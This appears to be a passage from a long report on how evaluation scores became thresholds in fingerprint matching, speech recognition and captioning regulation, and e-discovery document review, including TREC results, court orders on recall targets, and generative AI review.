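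The government has also kept the 2004 template format. Standards bodies produced newer versions around 2009, but Grother and colleagues declined to adopt them for these templates in 2013. The new versions were incompatible with the old ones, so readers would have had to support both, and they offered "essentially no performance advantages". This suggests that keeping the old format had sacrificed little performance by 2013.

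The earlier decision to use standard minutiae instead of companies' own formats reduced accuracy more, at least with one finger. With two fingers, the best companies lost very little accuracy. Grother and colleagues (2006) found that, at a setting that missed 0.5 percent of genuine pairs, Cogent's false match rate on the certification fingerprints rose from practically zero to 2 in 10,000, while NEC's and Sagem's stayed practically at zero. In those tests, each company's software used templates it had made itself. Accuracy fell further when software from different companies was combined, which has to be possible for a card to work at every agency.

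## Speech recognition scores as funding gates and caption rules

Word error rate became the standard measure of speech recognition because DARPA, a US funding agency, wanted proof of progress. Charles Wayne, a programme manager there, restarted US funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by building his programmes around evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won US funding at the time. DARPA paid for the research, NIST ran tests, and laboratories compared their systems' error rates. Regulators later wanted a comparable figure for television captions.

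### Word error rate

To calculate a word error rate (WER), a scorer lines up the software's transcript with a careful human one. The scorer counts the words the software got wrong (substitutions, *S*), left out (deletions, *D*) or added (insertions, *I*), and divides by the number of words in the human transcript, *N*:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Suppose a newsreader says "The council will not close the school on Monday" and the software writes "The council will now close school on a Monday". The software replaced "not" with "now", dropped the second "the" and added "a". Three errors in a nine-word sentence give an error rate of 33 percent.

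All three errors count equally, although only "now" reverses the meaning. Equal weights make the measure easy to compute and repeatable, which suits researchers comparing one version of a system with the next, but they suit buyers less well. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) examined automatic transcripts with uses such as police investigations in mind, and found two wrong place names even in the transcript with the fewest errors. Many of the wrong words sounded like the right ones and made sense in context, so a human checker would probably miss them. According to the study, companies selling such software will probably quote overall accuracy or word error rates to buyers, and neither figure would reveal this problem.

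Researchers have also come to doubt the measure. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) argued that lower error rates on academic benchmarks no longer brought practical value. Several years earlier, software had beaten the human error rate on the two most studied benchmarks, but it did not understand speech as well as people do.

### GALE's go or no-go targets

In 2005 DARPA launched GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), which aimed to turn Arabic and Chinese speech and text into English for the military. DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, the non-profit institute SRI International and the research contractor BBN Technologies. It could drop the worst team each year or close the whole programme. DARPA's contract with SRI priced the first phase alone at $13.9 million.

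Olive, who managed GALE, gave the program's starting point and targets in his slides *Language Research at DARPA* (2006). Bergstein reported BBN's first-year results in *High-tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* (2006).

| Input | Accuracy before GALE | First-year target | BBN, Arabic | BBN, Chinese | Fifth-year target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 75% | 75.3% | 75.2% | 95% |
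| Speech | 35% | 65% | 69.4% | 67.1% | 95% |

DARPA based the speech figures on the final English translation rather than on word error rates. Human editors made the fewest changes needed to give the machine's English the same meaning as a reference translation. Accuracy was 1 minus the ratio of edits to words. In Olive's example, the machine wrote that attackers had assassinated "one of the criminals in the city of penalty", where the human translator had "one of the criminal tyrants in the city of Baquba". The whole sentence needed 11 edits in 33 words, so it scored 67 percent.

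DARPA could have used BLEU, an automatic score based on the word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Olive thought BLEU was a great research tool but insensitive to accuracy, and he noted that it favoured statistical translation systems over other kinds. A funding gate based on BLEU might therefore have determined which kind of system researchers built.

The three teams largely met the first-year targets, and DARPA dropped no one, but it tightened the rule. From the second year, a team had to translate a very high percentage of documents with high accuracy, so several good translations could no longer make up for a bad one. John Makhoul, who led BBN's team, told Bergstein that the pressure had increased.

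DARPA still had discretion when a team fell short. In the third phase, BBN's team met all four Arabic translation targets but only one of the four Chinese targets, according to Makhoul's (2010) *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III*. These were the best results of any team, and the report also describes plans for the fourth phase.

### Effects on research choices

Makhoul describes how his team planned its work around the targets. After the third-phase tests, the team studied the documents that had failed, listed what caused most of the errors and proposed remedies for the next phase. It concluded that Chinese needed special effort. When combining several speech recognisers, the team also stopped treating word error rate as the goal and instead tuned the combination with a modified rate that penalised missing words more heavily, which made the translations slightly better.

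*Rosetta*, a set of slides by Roukos (2006), reports that IBM's word error rate on Arabic news broadcasts was 13.7 percent on its development recordings and 24.4 percent on the government's test. The error rate was particularly high on recordings from the Lebanese broadcaster LBC, because the team had very little LBC speech to train on. In future, the team wanted at least ten hours of speech from every source. That would help an analyst who monitors LBC, but not one who monitors a station missing from both the training data and the test.

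The IBM team also studied the test itself. It developed a way to estimate error rates on new recordings without a human transcript, and listed one use as predicting its results in government evaluations. Roukos calculated that a team needed about 100 documents near the target level to be 95 percent confident of passing.

Complaints about this kind of steering predated GALE. *Government Panel* (Wayne, 1992) summarises a discussion among officials and researchers. John Prange of the National Security Agency worried that evaluations pushed work towards whatever was easy to evaluate. Tim Anderson, from an Air Force laboratory, suspected that annual tests kept researchers using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen states. A visitor said frequent evaluations might encourage researchers to "hug the shore". A senior researcher replied that playing down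 evaluation would surely "torpedo progress", and an official in the audience added that anyone with an unconventional method still had to show it helped.

Two decades later, nearly all speech systems still used hidden Markov models. Cohen and Wegmann (2013) called such systems "maddeningly brittle" in the abstract of their talk *Ouch*. Cohen knew the evaluations firsthand because he had led SRI's GALE team. The method's long dominance fits Anderson's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Researchers may have kept the method because nothing else worked as well. Neural networks then displaced it within a few years, largely by achieving lower word error rates on the same tests. A shared score probably discourages work on a new method while it is still worse than the old one, then speeds its adoption once it is better.

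### The NER model

For live television, captioners often work as *respeakers*, who listen to a programme and repeat it to speech recognition software. Some errors are the respeaker's, such as leaving out a sentence, and others are the software's. The NER model, which Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez developed, counts the two kinds separately and weights each error by how much it harms the viewer's understanding:

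NER accuracy = (*N* − *E* − *R*) ÷ *N* × 100

*N* is the number of words and punctuation marks in the captions, *E* is the weighted total of editing errors, and *R* is the weighted total of recognition errors. A serious error, which gives viewers false but believable information, counts as 1. A standard error, which loses a complete point or makes it unintelligible, counts as 0.5. A minor error counts as 0.25.

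Take the newsreader's sentence again. It has nine words and a full stop, so *N* is 10. Two captions each get one word wrong:

| Caption | WER | Weight of the error | NER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council will **now** close the school on Monday. | 1 ÷ 9 = 11% | Serious, 1 | (10 − 0 − 1) ÷ 10 = 90% |
| The council will not close **a** school on Monday. | 1 ÷ 9 = 11% | Minor, 0.25 | (10 − 0 − 0.25) ÷ 10 = 97.5% |

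Parents who read the first caption would keep their children at home, so the NER model's lower score for it makes sense.

The usual benchmark for good live captions is an NER score of 98. The captioning company AI-Media, in *The Best Accuracy Measurement for Captions Yet*, credits this figure to the University of Roehampton team behind the NER model and adds that Romero-Fresco's surveys linked the scores to viewers' judgements. A score of 98 allows 2 points of error for every 100 words and punctuation marks. At 150 of these a minute, captions could contain three serious errors every minute and still reach 98.

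### Ofcom's measurement exercise

Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, kept receiving complaints about live captions (called subtitles in the UK). According to its *Measuring Live Subtitling Quality* (2014), Ofcom consulted on the problem in May 2013 and announced that October that it would ask broadcasters to measure accuracy, delay and speed. Broadcasters were to take the measurements every six months for two years, according to Ofcom's *The quality of live subtitling*. Broadcasters scored their own captions, and a team from Roehampton checked the scores for consistency.

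The exercise eventually covered 78,000 captions from all the terrestrial channels, according to *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*. The analysts used the NER model only to measure accuracy, and reported delay, speed and the *reduction rate* (the share of speech that captions leave out) separately.

Ofcom's second report found that broadcasters were starting to improve but that delay remained a problem, according to WiredGov's *Delays in TV subtitling remain an issue for viewers* (2014). Broadcasters had to report their scores but did not have to reach a particular score, so the exercise was still a research evaluation. But Lambourne (2015), a director at a subtitling company, warned in *Live Subtitle Quality* that regulation might change after the fourth report.

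Because the measurements had no pass mark, Ofcom was free to look for causes of poor captions. In its 2013 consultation, it had noticed that some recorded programmes arrived so late that they had to be captioned live. If producers delivered these programmes earlier, captioners could prepare the text in advance, and viewers would get better captions even if live captioning didn't improve. A broadcaster that only had to reach a score would have less reason to consider earlier delivery.

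### Canada's score of 98

Canada had a caption accuracy rule before it had a good way to measure accuracy. 3Play Media's *Navigating Broadcast Accessibility in Canada* (2023) describes an earlier requirement of 95 percent accuracy for live English captions. An accuracy standard had been in force since 2012, but its assessment method proved "ineffective and unworkable", according to the *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024). In December 2015, English-language broadcasters and groups representing caption users agreed to try the NER model.

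The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, turned the model into a rule over the next four years. A working group that included caption users and captioning companies wrote the Canadian NER Evaluation Guidelines, which set out how to score captions. The CRTC (2019) then asked for comments on the guidelines and a draft rule. The rule was to require broadcasters to "reach an accuracy level of 98" from 1 September 2019, as scored by certified evaluators, and a separate clause covered monitoring. The CRTC issued the final policy on 30 August 2019 with the guidelines in an appendix, which it corrected three weeks later.

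CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* words its caption requirements more carefully than most summaries do. It sets the requirement for live English captions at "at least 98", with no percent sign, but gives percentages for live French captions (85%) and recorded programmes (100%). Leaving out the percent sign is correct because 98 is a weighted score rather than a share of correct words. The score is also unrelated to Virginia's 98 percent, which was the share of true face matches that software found. Broadcasters must "reach" the English score but only "target" the other two.

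The Canadian number came from researchers but, unlike Virginia's, it isn't a de facto threshold. The CRTC was writing a conformance test, much as NIST did with fingerprint templates. It consulted on the number and the scoring method together, after caption users and broadcasters had agreed to evaluate the model.

In 2026 the CRTC extended captioning duties to online streaming services, which must caption their whole catalogues by 2031, as Hathout reports in *CRTC mandates closed captioning targets on streamers*. The deadlines he describes govern how much programming has captions, not how accurate the captions are.

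### Automatic captions for US telephone calls

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on test results without setting a minimum score for companies. It oversees a service that shows people with hearing loss captions of what the other person on a phone call is saying. A public fund pays the companies that provide the service, and human assistants had helped produce the captions. On 7 June 2018, the FCC (2018) adopted a ruling that made fully automatic captions eligible for payment too.

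The FCC based this decision on tests by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the government. Speech Technology's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that the coalition argued that MITRE worked in ideal laboratory conditions, used a small sample, tested different technologies in different ways and did not submit the study to peer review.

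The point about laboratory conditions is the strongest. IBM's error rate on Arabic news had nearly doubled when the recordings came from less familiar sources, and ordinary telephone calls vary at least as much as news broadcasts. The point about different methods is also serious if it is right, because the FCC needed to compare automatic captions with the existing service.

The same FCC document opened an inquiry into how to measure captioning companies' performance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Seeks to Fund IP Telephone Captioning Service* (2018). The FCC had agreed to pay for automatic captions before it had settled on metrics for them. Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) noted that work on the metrics was still under way and warned against rushing to certify companies. The FCC had a financial reason to move quickly, because the programme was growing fast and automatic captions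 cost less per minute.

The next safeguard was a check on real service. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) gave ClearCaptions conditional certification, which let it collect payment for automatic captions while the FCC verified the quality of the captions the company's registered users received. CaptionCall, which planned to use automatic captions when no human assistant was free, won conditional approval that August. The FCC (2023) gave ClearCaptions full certification for five years. This approach answers much of the objection about laboratory conditions, since the FCC could look at real calls before granting full certification. But without a published minimum score, outsiders have more difficulty judging whether a company deserved to pass.

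### Weaknesses of caption scores

NER evaluators have to judge how badly each error misleads viewers, and they may disagree. AI-Media maintains that different evaluators reach similar scores. GALE's results suggest that agreement on a ranking is easier to achieve than agreement on a level. Roukos reports that IBM's own editors rescored 18 Arabic news documents that the official editors had already scored:

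| Team | Error rate, official editors | Error rate, IBM's editors |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 19.2% | 32.9% |
| SRI | 20.2% | 32.9% |
| BBN | 21.0% | 34.0% |

Both groups of editors ranked BBN last, and neither found much difference between the teams. But if DARPA had applied its 75 percent accuracy target to these documents, all three teams would have passed under the official editors' scoring and failed under IBM's. IBM's editors may have made more changes than necessary. The official process also included a second round of editing and kept the better result for each passage, which cut IBM's error rate on news text from 21.2 to 16.5 percent. By comparison, BBN had cleared its first-year text targets by 0.3 points or less. A fixed scoring procedure is therefore more important for a pass mark than for a ranking, and Canada's certified evaluators and written guidelines are a sensible response.

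A broadcaster could also influence its score by choosing which programmes are tested. Suppose a tenth of its live programmes score below 98 and two are tested each month. If someone else picks them at random, the chance that a year of tests includes no programme below 98 is 0.9^24, or about 8 percent. If the broadcaster picks them, it can choose scripted news bulletins every time and avoid noisy panel discussions. The regulator could remove most of this freedom at little cost by selecting the programmes at random.

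Missing captions are harder to deal with because the NER model penalises them lightly. Suppose people on a programme speak 1,000 words, and the captioner drops 25 ten-word sentences but gets everything else right. Each lost sentence is a standard editing error, which counts as 0.5, so *E* is 12.5. The captions contain 750 words, and, ignoring punctuation, the score is (750 − 12.5) ÷ 750, or 98.3 percent. The captions still reach 98 percent even though viewers have missed a quarter of what people said. The word error rate would be 25 percent.

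This leniency is defensible because people often talk faster than viewers can comfortably read. A good captioner therefore condenses, and word error rate would count every omitted word as an error. But this justifies cutting repetition and filler more than it justifies cutting whole sentences. Ofcom's exercise addressed this by reporting the reduction rate next to the accuracy score, so readers could tell whether a captioner had achieved accuracy by leaving things out.

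Delay needs its own pass mark for the same reason. A respeaker who pauses to correct a mistake raises the accuracy score but delays the caption. If only accuracy has a pass mark, a captioning company gains by waiting, even if viewers read about a goal after it has been scored.

An average score can hide a very badly captioned broadcast. If nine programmes score 99 and one scores 89, the average is 98, but the tenth programme's captions have eleven times as much weighted error as each of the others. DARPA faced the same problem in GALE's first year and responded by requiring high accuracy on nearly every document. A caption rule could similarly require, say, 95 percent of programmes to score at least 98. This would be stricter on broadcasters with many unscripted programmes, which are harder to caption, but an average protects viewers of those programmes least.

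## Document search in lawsuits and the TREC Legal Track

US lawyers are familiar with a benchmark of finding about 75 percent of the relevant documents in a lawsuit. No general rule requires it, unlike the caption score that Canada's regulator wrote into a rule. The figure came from research, and a NIST evaluation helped introduce it to the courts.

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called *discovery*. The side that holds the documents searches them and hands over whatever is relevant and not legally privileged. Its lawyer must certify that the response follows a reasonable inquiry. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a tension in the federal rules. An incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer, but judges must limit discovery when its burden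 outweighs its likely benefit. The rules do not specify what share of the relevant documents is enough.

### From reading everything to training software

Lawyers traditionally had people read every document, which became very expensive once companies kept millions of emails. Keyword searches were cheaper but missed many relevant documents. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron told skilled paralegals to keep searching until they had at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each of 51 requests. The paralegals believed they had succeeded, but on average they had found 20 percent.

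*Technology-assisted review*, also known as predictive coding, uses software that learns from a lawyer's judgments. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck explains the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), the first US ruling to approve it. A senior lawyer marks a few thousand documents as relevant or not, and the software looks for properties that distinguish the two groups. It then predicts how the lawyer would mark other documents. Once its predictions match the lawyer's marks closely enough, it scores the whole collection, often from 0 to 100. People read the documents with high scores and check a sample of the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff et al., 2026) describes a later version in which the software keeps learning and updating its scores as reviewers mark more documents.

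Researchers judge a search by its recall (the true positive rate) and its *precision*, the share of the selected documents that are relevant. A single score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

A search with 40 percent recall and 60 percent precision has an F1 of 48 percent. F1 is closer to the lower of the two rates, so a search can't score well by selecting everything.

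### The TREC Legal Track

NIST hosts the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams try their search methods on shared collections. Its Legal Track ran from 2006 to 2011 and was meant to develop search technology for discovery. In the track's interactive task, teams received an invented legal complaint and requests for documents, and could use any mix of people and software to answer the requests.

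The 2008 task used about seven million documents released through tobacco lawsuits. In 2009 the organisers switched to 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company, and wrote seven search requests. One was for anything about destroying documents, and another was for anything about football and gambling on it.

For each request, a volunteer senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, decided what counted as relevant. Teams could ask this lawyer questions while they searched. After the teams had finished, law students or professional reviewers used guidelines written by the lawyer to mark a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, because nobody could read the whole collection for every request. Teams could appeal these marks, and the Topic Authority's ruling was final. The organisers then used the corrected sample to estimate each team's recall, precision and F1 for the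 full collection.

In 2010 the track added a test of whether teams knew how well they were doing. Teams had to estimate the probability that each of 685,592 Enron documents was relevant, according to *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues. From these estimates, the organisers could calculate the recall each team expected from its 20,000 highest-ranked documents and compare it with the official figure. The table shows the best ranking from each of four teams, averaged over eight requests. Two teams submitted the same ranking with several different estimates.

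| Team | Recall the team expected | Official recall |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox | 51.7% and 63.8% | 49.8% |
| Open Text | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| Democritus University of Thrace | 43.0%, 69.5% and 86.5% | 29.9% |

A lawyer who trusted the highest Thrace estimate would have believed the search had found nearly all the relevant documents, but it had missed 70 percent of them. A party's own prediction of its recall is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked a sample.

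TREC returned to the subject in 2015 and 2016 with its Total Recall Track. Systems submitted documents to a server, which immediately returned whether each one was relevant. The aim was to find nearly all the relevant documents while submitting as few irrelevant ones as possible.

### Software-assisted and manual review compared

Grossman and Cormack used the 2009 data to test whether software-assisted review could beat people reading every document. They took four results from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack worked on the entry, and one from H5, a San Francisco search company. For comparison, they took the reviewers' original marks on the samples, before any appeals, and calculated how those reviewers would have scored on the entire collection at the same error rates. They measured both kinds of review against the final marks.

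| Request | Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201, prepaid commodity deals | Waterloo | 77.8% | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| | Law students | 75.6% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 202, deals under an accounting standard | Waterloo | 67.3% | 88.4% | 76.4% |
| | Law students | 79.9% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| 203, financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 69.2% | 76.9% |
| | Professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
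| 204, destruction of documents | H5 | 76.2% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| | Professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% | 30.2% |
| 207, football | Waterloo | 76.1% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| | Professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| *Average* | *Software-assisted* | *76.7%* | *84.7%* | *80.0%* |
| | *Manual* | *59.3%* | *31.7%* | *36.0%* |

The software-assisted teams read between 0.5 and 4.1 percent of the collection for each request. Waterloo spent about 118 hours on its four requests, while H5 declined to give its hours. The gaps in average precision and F1 were far too large to be due to chance. On request 201, the students would have selected 19 irrelevant documents for every relevant one.

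Average recall was 76.7 percent for the software-assisted teams and 59.3 percent for the manual reviewers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two very poor results pulled the manual average down, and on the other three requests the manual reviewers found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. The data therefore support a claim about efficiency better than one about completeness, because the software-assisted teams found at least about as many relevant documents with much less reading and far fewer irrelevant documents.

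Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on the requests about document destruction and football. They judged 65 percent of the misses to be plain mistakes, such as passing over an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They attributed another 31 percent to misreading the guidelines and considered only 4 percent debatable.

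### Objections to the comparison

The final marks could be wrong, because the Topic Authority reconsidered only those that a team had appealed. Grossman and Cormack found a few errors that H5 and Waterloo had failed to appeal. They reply that such errors favour the manual reviewers, whose wrong marks then count as correct. This is a good answer for ordinary slips, but a weaker one where the meaning of a request was in doubt, because teams could discuss it with the Topic Authority and argue appeals, while the manual reviewers had no part in appeals. Grossman and Cormack point out that the reviewers also had an advantage, because their written guidelines were more detailed than anything the teams received.

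A second objection is that Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 teams that took part in 2009 because those two seemed most likely to show that software could improve on manual review. They knew beforehand that the two teams had the best results for their requests. To allow for this, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplied the probability of a chance result by 11, the number of teams. The differences in precision and F1 remained highly statistically significant.

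The correction accounts for luck, but two expert teams are still not representative of law firms that buy a product and switch it on. Grossman and Cormack claim only that software-assisted review *can* do better, and they warn that not all such reviews are equal.

The official scores are also uncertain because they depend on samples. In 2010 the organisers estimated that 2,544 documents were relevant to one request, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 479 to 4,608. Recall is calculated by dividing by that total, so it is just as uncertain. On another request, one Open Text entry had a measured recall of 100.6 percent, although true recall cannot exceed 100 percent. To account for sampling error in the 2009 data, Grossman and Cormack recalculated the differences on 100 random resamples and found that the average gap in recall might be due to chance. Recall was the least certain of their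 three averages, but it was often the one later users needed most.

### Da Silva Moore

Peck ruled in a sex discrimination case against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL, which involved about three million emails. MSL wanted to train software to rank the documents, then read and hand over only the top 40,000, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" (a purchase made without looking), because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked below the cut-off. He wanted to see the statistics before deciding where to stop.

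MSL and the plaintiffs agreed to train the software partly on a random sample of 2,399 documents. MSL would then correct it over seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each, and check 2,399 of the documents the software had rejected. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs all the non-privileged documents it had used for training, including the irrelevant ones. Peck accepted the plan but said he might order more rounds if the software was still doing "weird things".

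The plaintiffs objected that the method had no standard for judging whether its results were reliable. Peck thought this objection was premature because he could review the results later. He also rejected their argument that MSL's lawyers had to certify the production as complete, reasoning that no lawyer could honestly do that with three million emails. He had written earlier that he would look for "reasonably high recall and high precision", but he gave no number for either.

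### Where 75 percent came from

Two months later a Virginia state court considered a specific figure. Insurers and others had sued Landow Aviation and related companies after snow brought down three hangars at Dulles airport, destroying 14 private jets. According to Verga's *Reported Results in Global Aerospace*, this was the first case in which a judge approved technology-assisted review over the objections of the side requesting the documents.

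Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* (2012) estimates that reading its two million documents would take 20,000 hours and cost two million dollars. Landow proposed to use predictive coding and to stop once a sample showed that it had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. It justified the figure with Grossman and Cormack's averages of 59.3 percent for manual review and 76.7 percent for predictive coding, arguing that 75 percent was attainable and better than the traditional method. A footnote also mentions Blair and Maron's goal of 75 percent, but not as the reason for the proposal.

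The judge, James Chamblin, granted the motion on 23 April 2012. K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding* reproduces the substance of his order, a single paragraph that contains no recall figure. The order allows Landow to use predictive coding and the other side to complain later if the documents seem incomplete. Landow, the party that would have to meet the 75 percent figure, had therefore proposed it. The figure can easily be mistaken for the court's because the court approved the motion that contained it.

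The evidence for using 75 percent as a pass mark was thin. The gap in recall that Landow cited was not statistically significant, and the 76.7 percent came from five results by two expert teams working on Enron's emails. But Landow offered to sample the rejected documents, which lawyers rarely did after manual review or keyword searches. Its opponents could then check the result against the 75 percent figure.

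Later judges accepted the technology without adopting a minimum score. In his 2015 *Opinion & Order* in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck wrote that it was "now black letter law" that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review if it wished. Ahmadia and colleagues note that in 2024 a federal court in California ordered Uber to disclose its recall but declined to specify a percentage.

The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) comes closest to setting a judicial standard. It describes recall of around 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but adds that a score above or below that range does not prove whether a review was adequate, and that the number and nature of the missed documents also matter.

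The 75 percent recall target is therefore a convention. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review software company Relativity, call it a common misconception that a review is complete at some fixed recall, "often 75% or 80%". They argue that a high-stakes patent case may justify a different target from a routine employment dispute. Parties can still make a target binding by writing it into an agreement that a judge signs.

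### How uncertain a recall estimate is

To estimate recall, a party can draw a random sample from the whole collection, have a lawyer mark it, and count how many of the relevant documents in it the review had already found. Suppose the sample contains 100 relevant documents and the review had found 75 of them. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.085

True recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 84 percent, so the sample only weakly supports a claim that recall reached 75 percent. A review with a true recall of 70 percent would score 75 or more on such a sample about one time in six. To be 95 percent confident of having reached 75 percent, the party would need to find about 83 of the 100 relevant documents in the sample. A rule that sets a minimum recall should therefore specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval must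 reach it.

A large sample can contain too few relevant documents to measure recall precisely. The 2,399 documents in Da Silva Moore gave a margin of two percentage points for the share of the collection that is relevant, but the margin for recall is wider. If 5 percent of a collection is relevant, a sample of that size holds about 120 relevant documents, and the margin on a recall of 75 percent is about eight points. If 1 percent is relevant, the sample holds about 24 relevant documents, and the margin is 17 points. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 1,800 relevant documents, which would require a random sample of about 180,000.

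Many parties therefore measure *elusion*, the share of rejected documents that are relevant. Measuring it takes only a sample of the rejects, but the result is easy to misread. CloudNine reports that in Landow the software selected about 173,000 of 1.3 million documents, and roughly 80 percent of a sample of these were relevant. About 2.9 percent of the sampled rejects were possibly relevant. Those rates imply that the software found about 138,000 relevant documents and missed 33,000, for a recall of 81 percent. If it had found only 33,000 relevant documents and missed the same number, elusion would still have been 2.9 percent, but recall would have been 50 percent.

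### Narrowing the definition of relevance

A party can raise its measured recall without finding any more documents. Suppose a collection has 600 documents that are plainly relevant and 400 that are relevant only on a broad reading of the request. The software finds 540 of the first group and 120 of the second.

| Definition of relevance | Relevant documents | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1,000 | 660 | 66% |
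| Narrow | 600 | 540 | 90% |

The review fails a 75 percent target under the broad definition but passes easily under the narrow one. Plainly relevant documents are usually easier to find, so a narrower definition will tend to raise recall. The narrower definition may also be the right one. In the 2009 Enron test, the Topic Authority counted automatic warnings about full mailboxes as relevant to the destruction of documents, because they told employees to delete messages. Professional reviewers missed some of these warnings, and a lawyer in a real case might well agree with the reviewers.

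Even careful people disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack describe an experiment by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot in which two professional teams reviewed 5,000 documents from a telecoms merger. The teams agreed on only 28 percent of the documents that either had marked relevant. One team's recall was 77.1 percent when measured against the answers produced after a senior lawyer resolved the teams' disagreements, but 48.8 percent when measured against the original lawyers' selection. In another experiment, Ellen Voorhees had information experts mark the same documents. She concluded that about 65 percent recall at 65 percent precision was a practical upper limit, because people agreed with each other no better than that. H5 and Waterloo exceeded that limit on every request when measured against one lawyer's view of relevance.

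TREC's Topic Authority had no stake in any team's score. In a lawsuit, the searching side usually marks its own validation sample, and its lawyers know that marking a missed document relevant will lower their recall. The Broiler Chicken order reduces this problem by requiring the person who marks the sample to work without knowing how the review had treated each document. A court can also let the other side check the searching side's decisions. In June 2025 the judge in the Uber litigation allowed the company to inspect samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute the plaintiffs' decisions about relevance, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

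### TREC's limits on advertising

NIST lets face recognition companies publicise their scores if they add a disclaimer, but TREC's conditions of participation forbid advertising claims based on its results. Grossman and Cormack add that anyone who wanted the raw results had to sign an agreement limiting how they could be used.

Grossman and Cormack report that vendors also often used the Enron emails to demonstrate their products. The developers could have studied those emails for years, so a buyer could learn little from a demonstration about how well the software would work on their own files.

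TREC's numbers influenced courts despite the advertising ban. Grossman and Cormack published their averages in a law journal, where any lawyer could cite them. Landow did so within about a year, treating an average from five research entries as evidence of what predictive coding in general could achieve.

### Generative AI review

Reviewers can now write instructions describing what is relevant and have a large language model apply them to each document. Lower prices encourage this change. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 23 respondents gave per-document prices for both generative AI review and review by lawyers, and 18 of them put AI review in a lower price band.

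On 30 June 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on the document search method in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which subscribers accuse LinkedIn of overcharging them. In *The Scaffolding*, Malhotra and Lombardo treat the order as important early guidance. According to DISCO, which sells review software, LinkedIn planned to narrow the documents with 25 search terms and then have a generative AI tool review those that remained. The plaintiffs wanted the tool to review all the documents and asked for more validation figures, including elusion estimates.

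Beeler refused both requests. She treated the tool, Relativity aiR, as a form of technology-assisted review and applied the usual tests of reasonableness and proportionality, according to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that LinkedIn had already disclosed what the parties' agreement required. The plaintiffs also had not identified a specific deficiency. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want such figures to write them into the agreement before discovery begins.

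Narrowing the collection with search terms before using an AI tool can make recall look better than it is. If the search terms capture 80 percent of the relevant documents and the tool finds 90 percent of those, recall for the whole process is 72 percent, not 90. A validation sample must include the documents that the search terms removed, or it will miss the larger of the two losses. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in a 2025 case about insulin prices, both sides accepted that the software needed validation but disagreed about which documents the check should cover.

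A week after the LinkedIn ruling, another judge in the same federal district signed a much more demanding agreement in James v. Cerebras, a copyright case that authors brought against an AI company. Twigger describes its terms in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*. A party that uses AI to decide which documents to hand over must disclose the model and its instructions, and report any change to the instructions within three business days. It must sample the rejected documents with a margin of error of two percentage points and report recall, precision and elusion. If elusion exceeds 3 percent, the parties must meet and the searching party must correct the problem.

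The 3 percent figure is a trigger, and Landow's search would have stayed just under it while missing about 33,000 documents. A party could also lower its elusion by leaving more irrelevant documents in the collection. If 40,000 of a million rejected documents are relevant, elusion is 4 percent. Adding 500,000 irrelevant newsletters to the rejected documents lowers it to 2.7 percent, even though the search missed the same 40,000 documents. The Cerebras agreement makes this easier to detect because the other side also sees the recall estimate and the rules for choosing which documents the AI reads.

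Twigger, who advises lawyers on discovery, considers the Cerebras terms very demanding and notes that lawyers have generally treated recall of 70 to 80 percent as defensible. That range comes from the older software. Some lawyers now expect far more, and Ahmadia and colleagues quote a 2025 article saying that early studies suggest generative AI can find over 95 percent of relevant documents. If a tool can do that on a particular collection, a party that stops at 75 percent misses five times as many relevant documents as it needs to.

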